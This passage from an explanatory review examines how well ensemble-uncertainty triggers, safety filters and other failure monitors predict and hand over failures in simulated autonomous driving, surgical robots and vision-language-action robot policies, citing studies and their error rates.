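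The trained agent still crashed occasionally in the 100 test drives, but it had no collisions when the trigger was on. In one of the crashes, the agent failed to brake early enough, and its uncertainty score rose clearly while it was making the wrong choices. In a repeat of that drive with the trigger on, the car braked in time.

Epistemic uncertainty can help even in traffic like that of the training drives. Hoel and colleagues explain that some dangerous situations are so rare that the agent hardly met them in training. The networks never learned to offset their fixed random parts in those situations, so their outputs still differ. A trigger can therefore detect rare situations in familiar traffic as well as new kinds of traffic.

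They also set all the other cars to the same speed and raised it in steps from 10 to 20 metres per second. The trigger prevented most of the collisions that would have resulted. In one example, a car approaches at 20 metres per second, and the agent predicts that its own car will cross first. As the agent's car nears the last point at which it can still stop, the scores of all its actions exceed 0.2 and it brakes. The agent used the fallback in a growing share of drives as the speed rose.

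The perfect result in familiar traffic is limited evidence because the researchers chose the threshold using scores from the test drives themselves, not from a separate calibration set. Even with no collisions in 100 drives, the true collision rate could be as high as about 3 per cent, by the usual 95 per cent bound. The researchers reported no crossing times with the trigger on, so the delay it causes in ordinary traffic is unknown. Other cars appeared only on the crossing road, so none could hit the test car from behind when it braked.

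### What each prevented collision costs in waiting time

Hoel and colleagues did measure the downside in their 2021 study of Ensemble Quantile Networks. In their simulation, a 12-metre truck had to cross an intersection and yield to traffic that was partly hidden by obstacles. A new car entered the roads every two seconds on average. The researchers trained each agent with five different random seeds and tested it on 1,000 new drives. To cause more collisions, they made the crossing cars ignore the truck, which real drivers would not do. The collision rates are therefore useful for comparing agents but not for estimating real risk.

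One set of tests used a single quantile network with a threshold on aleatoric uncertainty, measured as the standard deviation of the estimated returns. When the uncertainty exceeded the threshold, the truck stopped before the intersection if it still could.

| Threshold | Collisions per 1,000 drives | Mean duration of a drive (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 17 | 33.0 |
| 4 | 9 | 33.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 34.7 |
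| 2 | 2 | 39.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 61.2 |

Compared with no threshold, a threshold of 2 prevents 15 collisions per 1,000 drives and adds 6.2 seconds to each drive, or about 410 seconds of waiting per prevented collision. Lowering the threshold to 1 prevents the last two collisions but adds another 22 seconds to each drive, or about 11,000 seconds (three hours) per additional prevented collision.

Most of this waiting was unnecessary. At the strictest threshold, the average drive was 28.2 seconds longer than without a trigger. Only 1.7 per cent of drives would have ended in a collision without the trigger, and no drive lasted longer than 100 seconds, so those drives account for at most 1.7 seconds of the increase. The other 26 seconds or more came from drives that would have ended without a collision anyway. The study gives no false-alarm rate, but false alarms can't have been rare if they added this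 much time.

Training the agent to be cautious, instead of adding a trigger, made the drives slower. An agent that maximised the average of its worst tenth of outcomes also had 2 collisions per 1,000 drives, but its drives took 45.0 seconds, against 39.2 with the trigger. Changing the training method reduced collisions even without added caution. A standard DQN had 40 collisions per 1,000 drives, and Ensemble Quantile Networks had 9 with no threshold active. That change removed 31 collisions per 1,000 drives, while a trigger added afterwards could have removed at most the remaining 9.

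To test epistemic uncertainty, the researchers raised the maximum speed of the crossing cars from the 15 metres per second used in training to 25. The truck started close to the intersection with a clear view, so that hidden cars would not affect the result. Without a trigger, an ensemble with priors had many more collisions as the cars got faster. With a strict enough threshold, collisions fell almost to zero, but more drives timed out, with the truck still waiting after 100 seconds.

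Waiting may be the right choice for a truck in unfamiliar traffic, but it leaves the task unfinished. A person or another system would have to get the truck across, and the simulation included neither. The ensemble also missed dangerous situations at higher speeds when it had too few networks or too weak a prior.

The two thresholds worked best together. In familiar traffic, Ensemble Quantile Networks with an aleatoric threshold of 1.5 had 3 collisions per 1,000 drives and took 47.2 seconds. Adding an epistemic threshold of 1.0 eliminated the collisions and raised the time only to 48.9 seconds. Tightening the aleatoric threshold alone until there were no collisions raised the time to 71.1 seconds. A plausible reason is that the remaining crashes came from rare situations in which the agent underestimated the risk, and catching those with a stricter limit on predicted risk adds a lot of time.

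### Comparing the agent with a planner

In all these tests, the engineers had to choose an uncertainty threshold. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, argue that preset thresholds may suit only particular scenarios and can still fail unexpectedly. They instead check whether the agent's action is likely to be better than the fallback's.

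The fallback is a complete driving program that uses no machine learning. It generates seven possible paths, predicts where the other vehicles will go and discards any path that would lead to a collision. It then follows the remaining path that scores best on comfort and progress, or brakes if none is left. The learned agent has ten Q-networks and chooses from the same paths.

At each decision, every network compares the agent's action $a_{\text{agent}}$ with the planner's action $a_{\text{planner}}$, and the system computes the share of networks that prefer the agent's:

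$$P(s) = \frac{\text{number of networks with } Q_k(s,a_{\text{agent}}) > Q_k(s,a_{\text{planner}})}{10}$$

The car takes the agent's action only if the share of networks that give it a higher Q-value than the planner's action exceeds a limit, its average Q-value is at least as high as that of the planner's action, and both actions have had enough training in similar states. Otherwise the planner drives. Suppose the agent's action is to go, the planner's is to wait, and seven of the ten networks give going the higher Q-value. With a limit of 0.8 the car waits, and with a limit of 0.5 it goes if the other two conditions are also met.

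Adding a constant to all Q-values changes their coefficient of variation, and multiplying them all by ten changes their variance, but neither changes which action each network votes for. The limit on the share of votes therefore doesn't depend on the size of the rewards.

Zhou and colleagues claim that the combined system should always perform at least as well as the planner. Each network learns the value (Q-value) of taking an action now and letting the planner drive from then on. If an action has a higher value than the planner's choice, taking it once and then returning to the planner improves the result. Doing this wherever possible can't make the result worse than the planner alone. This is a standard result in reinforcement learning, and it holds if the Q-values are correct.

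But the Q-values are the networks' own estimates. If all ten networks underestimate how fast an oncoming car will arrive, they will all rate going as better, and the vote will approve a dangerous action. The bound therefore limits the agent's performance loss only to the extent that the ensemble's estimates are accurate.

Requiring enough training in similar states gives some protection against shared errors. The system divides each measurement of the traffic into steps of a tenth of its range and counts how often training used each combination. In three example situations, the variance of the Q-values was 0.005 after 431 training uses, 0.013 after 38 and 0.017 after none. A threshold on variance alone could easily fail to separate the last two situations, whose counts are clearly different. Counting is feasible for a few positions and speeds, but hardly for camera images, which almost never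 repeat.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a left turn at a junction without traffic lights. Over 1,000 attempts, the combined system's success rate rose from 67.2 per cent early in training to 94.8 per cent at the end. It beat the planner at every stage, while the learned agent alone needed about 120,000 training steps to match the planner. In one example, the agent was about to accelerate into the path of a turning car, in a situation for which it had no training data. The planner braked almost to a standstill, and the agent drove on 0.4 seconds later.

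We can't tell from these figures how many collisions the system prevented. An attempt counted as a failure if the car crashed or stood still for five seconds, and the researchers report only the combined success rate. The agent's reward was 1 for getting across and 0 for either crashing or getting stuck, so training didn't favor waiting over crashing.

The tests also showed that false alarms can cause problems other than sudden braking. Once the agent had finished training, requiring more than 40 per cent of the networks to prefer its action lowered the success rate, because control went more often to a planner that drove less well than the agent. The 40 per cent figure comes from one junction. The method replaces a threshold on uncertainty with limits on the vote and the training count, which are easier to interpret, but engineers still have to set them by hand.

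### Thresholds that move with the data

In *Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) repeat the criticism that thresholds are often limited to particular scenarios, and add that braking as a fallback can delay traffic. Their fallback is a safety filter that calculates the smallest change to the agent's steering and acceleration needed to keep the car far enough from other vehicles and the edge of the road.

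An ensemble of critics compares the agent's original action with the filtered one. The share of critics that must prefer the original action rises gradually with uncertainty instead of switching at one fixed value. If the current uncertainty is higher than 90 per cent of the values collected so far, the required share is more than 90 per cent. At an average level of uncertainty, just over half is enough.

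They tested it on 200 simulated drives each for turning left, going straight and turning right. They counted a drive as frozen if it took longer than 20 seconds.

| System | Collisions | Frozen drives |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the filter | 10.5% | 1.2% |
| Filter always on | 2.8% | 27.8% |
| Filter used according to uncertainty | 3.7% | 4.7% |

Out of 600 drives, the system that used uncertainty had about 22 collisions and the permanent filter had about 17, a difference that could be due to chance. The car froze in only 28 drives with the uncertainty-based system, compared with 167 with the permanent filter. The permanent filter froze the car in almost half the drives where it was going straight. These results are the clearest case for a trigger among the driving tests, because they compare it with keeping the safety mechanism on all the time. But the traffic was the same kind as in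 training, so the results don't show how the system would behave in unfamiliar conditions. The filter also guarantees safety for only one step at a time and doesn't account for how other vehicles' movements may change.

Unlike a fixed threshold, a percentile also has the drawback of measuring how high the uncertainty is relative to recent values, not how high it is in absolute terms. If the system keeps collecting values while the car spends an hour in unfamiliar traffic, the percentile rises and the system allows more uncertainty. Even in perfectly familiar traffic, the uncertainty will be above the 90th percentile a tenth of the time.

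### Advice in training and a guard on the road

Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, also reject fixed thresholds, because the size of the uncertainty scores is unknown in advance and the scores change as the agent learns. They used uncertainty mainly to decide when the agent should get help during training. The agent controlled a car's speed at intersections without traffic lights in CARLA, using a camera image and a map made from laser scans.

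Whenever the agent's epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty was high compared with recent values, CARLA's own driving program, which has access to the exact state of every vehicle, took over for five steps. The agent learned from what the program did, then had to drive alone for at least five steps. In dense traffic, this raised the success rate from 67.0 per cent to 73.5 per cent. Taking over for just one step at a time brought almost no gain. Allowing takeovers during 75 per cent of training instead of 50 per cent reduced the success rate to 64.2 per cent, which was lower than with no takeovers.

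These gains are not evidence that a trigger prevents crashes on the road. In the final tests, the agent drove without the driving program and could not hand over control, so the gains came from its improved driving.

Abouelazm and colleagues separately tested a run-time guard that used only aleatoric uncertainty. It slowed the car towards a stop whenever the uncertainty score exceeded the 90th percentile of validation-set scores. With the guard, the success rate of their best agent rose from 73.5 to 76 per cent, but that of a second version, which measured epistemic uncertainty differently during training, fell from 72.6 to 71 per cent.

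The guard therefore helped one agent slightly and may have harmed the other, but both changes are smaller than the variation between runs, which was 4 to 5 percentage points. The failures include collisions, leaving the road and running out of time, so the guard could have prevented some crashes while causing a similar number of timeouts. At the chosen threshold, it would also interrupt about one moment in ten in traffic like the validation set's, which is a lot for a car with passengers.

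### Tests on real vehicles

There is almost no evidence from real vehicles, and all six of these studies tested their triggers only in simulators. Hoel and colleagues cite a few earlier projects that trained a driving agent in simulation and then put it in a real vehicle, and one that trained an agent directly in a real vehicle for a limited task, but those agents did not estimate their confidence. Researchers have also used uncertainty to keep an off-road rally car away from unfamiliar states, but that work did not test a handover either.

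The simulators also made the task easier by giving five of the six agents the positions and speeds of other vehicles as numbers; only the agent from Abouelazm and colleagues had to work from images. On the road, errors in those measurements could raise the uncertainty score in harmless traffic or hide a car that should have raised it. In 2021, Hoel and colleagues left sensor noise to future work and planned tests in more scenarios and other simulators before any in the real world.

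Real traffic is also far more varied. Zhou and colleagues' agent needed 120,000 frames of driving to match the planner, and they point out that this was enough only for the one junction they had designed. In a real city, an agent might remain unreliable for much longer, and its trigger would have to work throughout that time.

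## Have uncertainty triggers worked on surgical robots?

An uncertainty trigger caught 19 of 21 failures on a real surgical robot handling animal tissue in a laboratory, and raised false alarms in 4 of the 19 runs that would have succeeded. A second trigger flagged unfamiliar scenes in a suturing simulator, but its developers reported no error rates for it. The tissue policy learned from random movements in a simulator, and the suturing policy learned by imitating demonstrations. Neither used reinforcement learning.

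### Pulling tissue into shape

*Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (Thompson, Koe and colleagues, 2025) tested the first of these triggers on the da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a robot that surgeons operate by remote control. The robot had to grasp a piece of tissue and move it into a required shape. A person first produced each shape by remote control to make sure it was possible. The researchers then put the tissue back and gave the robot the recorded shape as its goal.

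The policy is an existing network called DeformerNet. It receives the tissue's current shape as a cloud of points from a depth camera, along with the goal shape and the point where the gripper holds the tissue. It outputs how far to move the gripper and how to turn it. The robot makes that movement, takes a new image and repeats this until the proposed movement is close to zero.

DeformerNet learned by self-supervision, meaning the training program produced the correct answers itself. In a simulator, the program gripped a soft box, moved the gripper at random and recorded the box's shape before and after. The network learned to infer the movement from the two shapes. Training used no reward and no expert, so this policy, like the suturing policy, has no Q-values.

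Thompson and colleagues trained five copies on the same 11,566 simulated examples, each starting from different random weights. The robot follows the average of the five proposals. The disagreement about position is the average squared distance between each proposal $\hat p_i$ and the mean $\hat p$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \lVert \hat p_i - \hat p \rVert^2$$

For rotation, they average the angle between each network's proposal and the ensemble's.

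The ensemble completed all 20 trials on chicken muscle with good grasping points and simple goals. It completed only one of 15 trials under unfamiliar conditions: poor grasping points, new tissue shapes, or goals that needed several different movements, such as lifting an edge and laying it down elsewhere.

They also built a version with Monte Carlo dropout, but it failed all ten of its trials under familiar conditions, so they continued with the ensemble alone. The paper's abstract says that ensembles give a stronger signal of success or failure than dropout, but on the real robot the dropout version was unusable as a policy, regardless of how good its uncertainty estimates were.

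### The change in disagreement worked better than the amount

The most obvious score is the disagreement itself, but it barely distinguished successful trials from failures. Thompson and colleagues recorded it in 30 trials on chicken muscle, some familiar and some not. They compared its distributions in successful and failed trials using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they separate. The divergence was only 0.36 for position and 0.51 for rotation.

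They got a much clearer separation from the change in disagreement after the robot's first movement:

$$u(1) = \mathrm{Var}_1 - \mathrm{Var}_0$$

The divergence rose to 3.11 for position and 4.08 for rotation. The disagreement tended to fall more sharply after the first movement in successful runs than in failed ones. A plausible reason is that some goals make the networks disagree more from the start, even when the robot can reach them. Comparing each run with its own starting point would remove that difference.

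The researchers used the same 30 trials as their calibration set and chose thresholds of −0.310 for position and −0.487 for rotation. For example, if the disagreement about position falls by 0.5 after the first movement, the change of −0.5 is below the threshold and the robot continues. If the disagreement falls by only 0.1, the change of −0.1 is above the threshold and a person takes over by remote control.

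If an alarm goes off after the first movement, the robot has probably done little to the tissue. But a threshold applied only to the first movement can't catch a problem that begins later, such as tissue slipping out of the gripper halfway through.

### Error rates in 40 trials

With the thresholds fixed, Thompson and colleagues ran 20 new trials on chicken muscle and 20 on beef. Left to itself, the ensemble would have failed in 21 of the 40. Adding up the results for the two tissues gives these totals:

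| Threshold on | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Missed-failure rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 19 of 21 | 2 | 4 of 19 | 9.5% | 21.1% |
| Rotation | 19 of 21 | 2 | 8 of 19 | 9.5% | 42.1% |
| Both (either can raise the alarm) | 20 of 21 | 1 | 9 of 19 | 4.8% | 47.4% |

The position threshold did better than the rotation threshold here, missing the same number of failures with half the false alarms. Its true error rates are very uncertain because there were so few trials. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 1 to 30 per cent for missed failures and about 6 to 46 per cent for false alarms.

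The thresholds were set using chicken tissue but worked at least as well on beef. The position threshold missed one failure on each tissue and raised 3 false alarms in 9 successful runs on chicken, compared with 1 in 10 on beef. This is encouraging because patients' tissue also varies, but chicken and beef muscle on a bench cover only a small part of the range surgeons encounter.

Whether to use one threshold or both depends on what a false alarm costs. Thompson and colleagues count that cost in failures too, because a person called away for nothing might neglect another patient or robot. If $p$ is the probability that a false alarm causes a failure elsewhere, the best trigger minimises

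$$\text{missed failures} + p \times \text{false alarms}$$

If a fraction $p$ of false alarms lead to a failure somewhere else, then on these 40 trials the position threshold gives $2 + 4p$ failures and both together give $1 + 9p$. Using both is better only if $p$ is below 0.2, which is one false alarm in five.

### What the headline figures count

Thompson and colleagues report that the trigger raised the success rate from 47.5 per cent to 95 per cent. The higher figure includes every task that a person finished. With the position threshold, the 40 trials divided as follows:

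- In 15 trials, the robot succeeded without requesting help.
- In 2 trials, the robot failed without requesting help.
- In 23 trials, the robot requested help and a person completed the task. The robot would have failed 19 of these and succeeded in the other 4.

The 95 per cent success rate therefore combines 15 successes by the robot and 23 by a person. The robot finished fewer tasks alone than the 19 it would have finished without the trigger. A person operating the robot in all 40 trials might well have reached 100 per cent, so the success rate alone doesn't show that the trigger is useful.

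A better argument for the trigger is that it let the person leave the robot alone in 17 of the 40 trials, although two of those 17 failed. The trigger also did far better than chance. It handed over 23 trials and caught 19 of the 21 failures, while handing over 23 trials at random would have caught about 12.

The paper also reports that the trigger still allowed autonomous operation in about 78.9 per cent of trials. That figure counts only the 19 runs that needed no help, in 15 of which the robot made no request. Across all 40 trials, the robot made no request in 17 (42.5 per cent) and succeeded on its own in 15 (37.5 per cent). These shares would be higher in easier conditions, since the ensemble alone failed in more than half of these trials.

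### The same thresholds on a two-armed task

Thompson and colleagues then tried the same thresholds, unadjusted, on a two-arm task. A person controlled the left arm throughout, and the ensemble controlled the right arm unless it requested help. Only one of the ten trials needed a handover. The position threshold triggered seven requests, including false alarms in six of the nine trials that needed no handover. The rotation threshold triggered one request, in the trial that needed it.

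All the tasks succeeded with either threshold, but rotation was now the better of the two. If a team had chosen the position threshold based on the 40 single-arm trials, it would have interrupted two thirds of the good runs. Thompson and colleagues conclude that the position threshold must be recalibrated for this task. Rotation's perfect result is weak support for using it instead, because the sample included only one failure and so shows almost nothing about how often rotation would miss failures.

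### A second team's test of the signal

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, adapted the same idea to policies trained by imitation. They trained three networks per task and tracked how the networks' disagreement about position changed. Two tasks, picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post, were simulated. The other two, pulling back synthetic tissue and inserting a shunt (a small tube), ran on a real da Vinci Research Kit.

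Across 320 failing runs, the adapted signal caught 32.2 per cent. It raised 2 false alarms in 80 successful runs. The result varied greatly with the kind of failure:

| Failure | Caught |
|---|---|
| Robot drops the needle or the ring | 34 of 40 |
| Stray needle appears beside the tissue | 10 of 10 |
| Robot loses its grip on the tissue | 6 of 10 |
| Shunt is out of line with the opening | 0 of 10 |
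| Needle or ring slides within the grip | 0 of 40 |

The sliding objects show a basic limit of using disagreement between networks as a warning. If the networks don't detect that the needle has shifted, they can keep proposing the same next movement, and their agreement then doesn't indicate whether the stitch will work.

Huang and colleagues used a different kind of policy from Thompson and colleagues, and three networks instead of five. They induced many of the failures in the middle of a run, whereas Thompson and colleagues had tried to predict failure from the first movement. Huang and colleagues also set a much stricter threshold, the highest score in 19 successful calibration runs, which should produce fewer false alarms and more misses. But the strict threshold doesn't explain all the misses, because the signal still caught only 34.4 per cent of failures when they chose thresholds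 afterwards to allow false alarms in 5 per cent of successful runs. Their own detector, which checks whether the camera image changes as expected after each movement, caught 95.6 per cent, also with 2 false alarms.

### Suturing in a simulator

Empleo and colleagues' suturing trigger monitors an ensemble of diffusion policies. Before each batch of movements, it computes the variance of the networks' proposals in each dimension and the covariance between dimensions, then uses the largest absolute value as its uncertainty score.

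To decide whether a score is unusual, the system uses a likelihood-ratio test, for which the researchers fit a normal distribution to the scores from familiar scenes. For a new score $x$, the test compares how well this familiar distribution explains it with how well the best-fitting alternative does:

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{likelihood of } x \text{ under the familiar distribution}}{\text{likelihood of } x \text{ under the best-fitting alternative}}$$

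The ratio is near 1 when the familiar distribution fits the score about as well as any distribution could, and near 0 when it fits badly. The system treats a scene with a ratio near 0 as unfamiliar. In the simplest case, where the spread is fixed and the test checks one score at a time, the test is an ordinary threshold. At a 5 per cent significance level, it rejects any score more than 1.96 standard deviations from the mean. If familiar scores average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the alarm sounds above about 0.14.

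Empleo and colleagues multiply the measured spread by a factor before using it, and an engineer can change that factor to make the trigger more or less sensitive. The 5 per cent false-alarm rate also depends on the scores following a normal distribution. Measures of spread often have a long upper tail, which would push the rate above 5 per cent.

They tried the trigger in four situations, all in simulation:

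| Change to the scene | Runs | What the trigger did |
|---|---|---|
| Robot drops the needle | 12 | Drop at step 8, alarm at step 30 |
| Camera moves to a poor angle | 8 | Alarm active through much of the task |
| Suturing pad moves before insertion | 9 | Alarm only after abrupt or large movements |
| Suturing pad moves after insertion | 27 | Alarm at about step 70 |

The 22-step delay after the dropped needle is the most worrying result, because the robot cannot complete the stitch once it loses the needle. Empleo and colleagues suggest that the image hardly changes when the needle falls because the gripper and the pad hide most of it. The score depends on the camera image, which this important failure changed less than a harmless shift of viewpoint would.

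The moved camera produced the opposite problem. Surgeons move the camera all the time, so a policy that works from only a few angles would often hand back control. Empleo and colleagues deliberately chose a bad angle, and they suggest the alarm could be useful in operations such as gallbladder removal, where certain structures must stay in view. When the pad moved before insertion, the uncertainty often rightly stayed low, because the new image resembled one of the many starting positions in the demonstrations and the policy aimed again.

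These tests can't show how often the detector misses a failure, because the researchers applied it to the highest score across all the runs in each situation. The alarm at step 30 therefore marks when the most uncertain of the 12 runs crossed the threshold, and others may have crossed it later or not at all. Taking the highest score also makes a false alarm more likely in the familiar part of a task. The experiment shows that disagreement rises when the scene changes, but a surgeon would also need to know how often it rises in time.

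### Limiting the motion if detection fails

Empleo and colleagues added a separate filter in case the detector misses a dangerous movement. The filter is a control barrier function, a mathematical rule that limits a machine's velocity to keep it inside a region defined as safe.

The safe region is an ellipsoid around the wound. If $D_x$, $D_y$ and $D_z$ are the distances from its centre along three axes, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the ellipsoid's half-lengths, the barrier function is

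$$h = 1 - r^2, \qquad r = \sqrt{(D_x/a)^2 + (D_y/b)^2 + (D_z/c)^2}$$

Here $r$ is the fraction of the way from the centre to the boundary, so $h$ equals 1 at the centre, 0 on the boundary and less than 0 outside. Whenever the policy proposes a velocity $\dot x_n$, the filter replaces it with

$$\dot x_s = \dot x_n + \max\left(-n \cdot \dot x_n - \alpha h,\; 0\right) n$$

where $n$ is a direction of length 1 pointing towards the centre and $\alpha$ sets how strict the filter is. The effect is to cap the outward speed at $\alpha h$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 10 millimetres per second. Halfway to the boundary, $h$ is 0.75 and the instrument may move outwards at up to 7.5 millimetres per second. Nine tenths of the way out, the limit is 1.9, and at the boundary it is zero. Movements towards the centre pass through unchanged, so the robot can carry on with the stitch as long as it doesn't pull the needle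 away from the wound.

The guarantee holds only if the robot follows the corrected velocity quickly and accurately. The simulator couldn't run the control loop faster than once per second, so Empleo and colleagues tested the filter offline by applying it to a needle-tip path recorded from one run. The original path left the ellipsoid, but the filtered path stayed inside it. The real robot accepts commands at least 100 times per second, which should remove that obstacle. However, its cables stretch and slacken and its sensors are at the motors, so the computed position of the instrument can be wrong. The filter would then enforce the boundary in the wrong place.

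Someone also has to define the region. Empleo and colleagues suggest that the surgeon could draw it on a screen, or that a team could plan it before the operation and use cameras to align it with the patient. Even a perfectly placed region guards against only certain failures. If the robot drops the needle, its empty gripper can go through the motions of a stitch without leaving the ellipsoid, so the filter would have nothing to correct and the trigger would have to catch the failure.

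A barrier function becomes harder to apply when a person and a robot move an instrument together. Zhang, Handwerker and Varga (2026) explain in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* that a filter based on one then needs a suitable model of how the two interact. They build the geometric limits into the policy's training instead, and describe the two approaches as complementary.

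### Reinforcement learning without a handover trigger

Reinforcement learning already works on surgical robots for simple tasks. In *SurgIRL*, Ho, Chiu and colleagues (2024) trained policies in simulation and ran them on a real da Vinci Research Kit. The five manipulation tasks included picking up a needle, retrieving gauze and passing a needle between two arms. The robot succeeded in 97 of 100 trials, and in at least 18 of 20 for each task. Tracking software and printed markers supplied the positions of the instruments and objects, so the policies did not need to interpret raw images.

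Ho and colleagues did not build a trigger, although disagreement among the critics used in their training method could in principle supply an uncertainty score. A trigger would be hard to evaluate because their system rarely fails. At 3 failures per 100 trials, it would take about 700 trials to collect the 21 failures that Thompson and colleagues had.

Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning in a system that needs no handover because the operator and robot always share control. The robot's force is added to the operator's to move a simulated instrument around an obstacle. The team trained some robot policies with a second learned policy in place of the human, and others with a fixed formula for human control. In tests with two human operators, the policies trained with the formula were faster and succeeded in every recorded trial. Those trained with a learned partner pushed against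 the operator more. Sharing control throughout removes the need to decide when to call the person, but the person may then have to work against the robot.

Other surgical systems do act on confidence. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier robot for closing the vaginal cuff, the wound left after a hysterectomy, which handed control to a human supervisor based on its confidence. They class it with monitors that must be trained on labelled errors or outcomes, whereas an ensemble needs examples of failure only to set its threshold. The review *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025) lists a robotic assistant that recognises what the surgeon is doing and adjusts its speed according to confidence thresholds. Slowing down is a milder response than handover and disrupts the operation less when the alarm is false.

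### Living tissue

Both uncertainty triggers were tried on dead muscle on a bench, which doesn't bleed or move with breathing, so neither has been tested under the conditions of an operation. Learned policies have already been used in live animals. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion policy by imitation to remove the appendix from live rabbits. They recorded 849 demonstrations from a surgeon's hand-held instruments in four rabbits, then used the policy on four others. It completed three of the four operations under the surgeon's supervision.

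The system had to pass five checks before it could switch on the electric current that cuts tissue. The policy's request had to exceed a threshold and occur twice in a row, the cutting instrument's jaw had to be closed, the system had to be armed, and the operator had to release an interlock. An engineer can test each of these conditions directly, which is much harder to do with an estimate of a network's uncertainty.

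One part of the system did fail on unfamiliar input. A separate network that was supposed to recognise the stage of the operation from video did not work with the endoscope used in the final operations, so the surgeon had to select each stage by pressing a key. Uncertainty triggers are meant to detect this kind of mismatch, and testing one on recordings from that endoscope would be an easy way to find out whether it could.

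Policies trained by reinforcement learning have also been tested on living tissue. In work cited by Yee and colleagues, Long and colleagues trained policies in simulation and tested them in a live animal. The robot held back tissue, picked up gauze and placed clips without electrosurgery.

### How much autonomy surgeons and regulators allow

A handover trigger is useful only if the robot has control to give back, and most robots in hospitals don't. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* places most commercial systems at level 0 (no autonomy). Lee and colleagues, who searched US Food and Drug Administration records, placed most robots at level 1 (assistance). The two sources draw the line between these levels differently, but the surgeon remains in control throughout at both levels.

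Zhang and colleagues say full autonomy is difficult to introduce widely because of safety, regulation and accountability. Accountability is a particular problem when a trigger misses a failure, since the surgeon was relying on it to request help. *General-purpose foundation models for increased autonomy in robot-assisted surgery* (2024) treats the decision to hand over control as the most immediate concern in giving surgical robots more autonomy. It recommends calibrating the robot's confidence on separate data to reach a statistically guaranteed level of success while asking for as little help as possible.

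The evidence is far from supporting such a guarantee for surgery. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a trigger misses fewer than 1 per cent of failures, a team would need to test it on about 300 failing runs and have it catch every one. Thompson and colleagues had 21 failing runs, and their best single threshold missed two.

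## Do other warning signals predict robot failures better than uncertainty?

Several other signals predict robot failures better than the uncertainty scores they have been compared with. But those scores mostly measure how much a single policy's proposed actions vary, so the comparisons are little evidence of how well an ensemble would have predicted failures. All the policies below were trained by imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

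Researchers tested most monitors from 2025 and 2026 on vision-language-action models (VLAs), large policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers build a VLA by taking a model already trained on images and text and training it further on recorded demonstrations of many robot tasks. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports that VLAs succeed in up to 80 or 90 per cent of attempts at tasks from their training, but in only 30 to 60 per cent of attempts at new ones. A monitor therefore has many failures to detect, but it can't treat every new task as a failure because many attempts succeed.

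### Plans that contradict each other

Many robot policies plan a sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again. For example, if a policy plans 16 steps and carries out the first 8, the last 8 steps of the old plan cover the same moments as the first 8 of the new one. If the policy is working well, these overlapping steps should roughly match. A failing policy might keep switching between plans to pass an obstacle on the left and on the right until the robot hits it.

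Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, used this inconsistency as one of two signals in a monitor called Sentinel. They tested it on diffusion policies, whose plans for the same image vary by chance, so Sentinel draws many plans each time and measures the distance $D_i$ between the old set and the new set over the steps they share. The score is the running total:

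$$\eta = D_1 + D_2 + \dots + D_n$$

Sentinel doesn't need data from failed runs. Agia and colleagues set its threshold so that 95 per cent of successful calibration runs stayed below it. They used 50 runs for each simulated task and 10 for a real-world task.

In one simulated task, two robots had to close a box that was an unfamiliar size in some runs. The inconsistency score detected 99 per cent of the failures and raised false alarms in 6 per cent of the successful runs. The variance of the policy's proposals, with a threshold set in the same way, detected only 26 per cent of the failures, with 4 per cent false alarms. As in suturing, the proposals may vary widely only because the task has several good solutions.

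The same test shows that unfamiliarity can be a poor predictor of failure. Three detectors measured how far each observation was from those in the calibration runs. With unfamiliar boxes, the policy still succeeded in 41 per cent of runs, but all three detectors raised a false alarm in every successful run.

A policy can also fail without changing its plan, such as when it stalls or puts an object in the wrong place. In tests made up mostly of such failures, inconsistency caught only 44 per cent of failures. Sentinel's other signal is meant for these cases and comes from a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. The model is given a video of the run, a description of the task and the time limit, and judges whether the robot is making progress. Using both signals raised the share of failures caught to 93 per cent and the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points. When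 given a single image instead of the video, the model classed every run as a failure. It took 14 seconds on average to answer, which may be acceptable for a stalled robot but not for one about to hit something.

Agia and colleagues also tested Sentinel on a real robot that pushed a chair into place, in 10 successful runs and 10 failed ones. Output variance detected 6 of the failures, inconsistency detected 8, and the vision-language model detected 9. Sentinel, which combines the last two signals, detected all 10. It raised one false alarm, and its alarms came after 9.6 seconds on average.

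### Requiring two warnings at once

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) point out that a running total can end up higher in a failing run simply because the run is longer. Failing runs often continue until time runs out, while successful ones end early. They found that running totals worked much better on tasks where failures lasted much longer than successes, and that the alarms came late. Their own monitor, FIPER, adds up scores over recent steps only.

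One of FIPER's two scores measures how far an observation is from those in successful runs. A network with fixed random weights converts each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network, trained on successful runs, learns to predict that list. The prediction error is small in familiar scenes and usually larger in unfamiliar ones. Hoel and colleagues' randomized priors work on a similar principle. FIPER applies the method to the policy's internal summary of the camera image, where differences are more likely to affect the policy than differences in the raw pixels.

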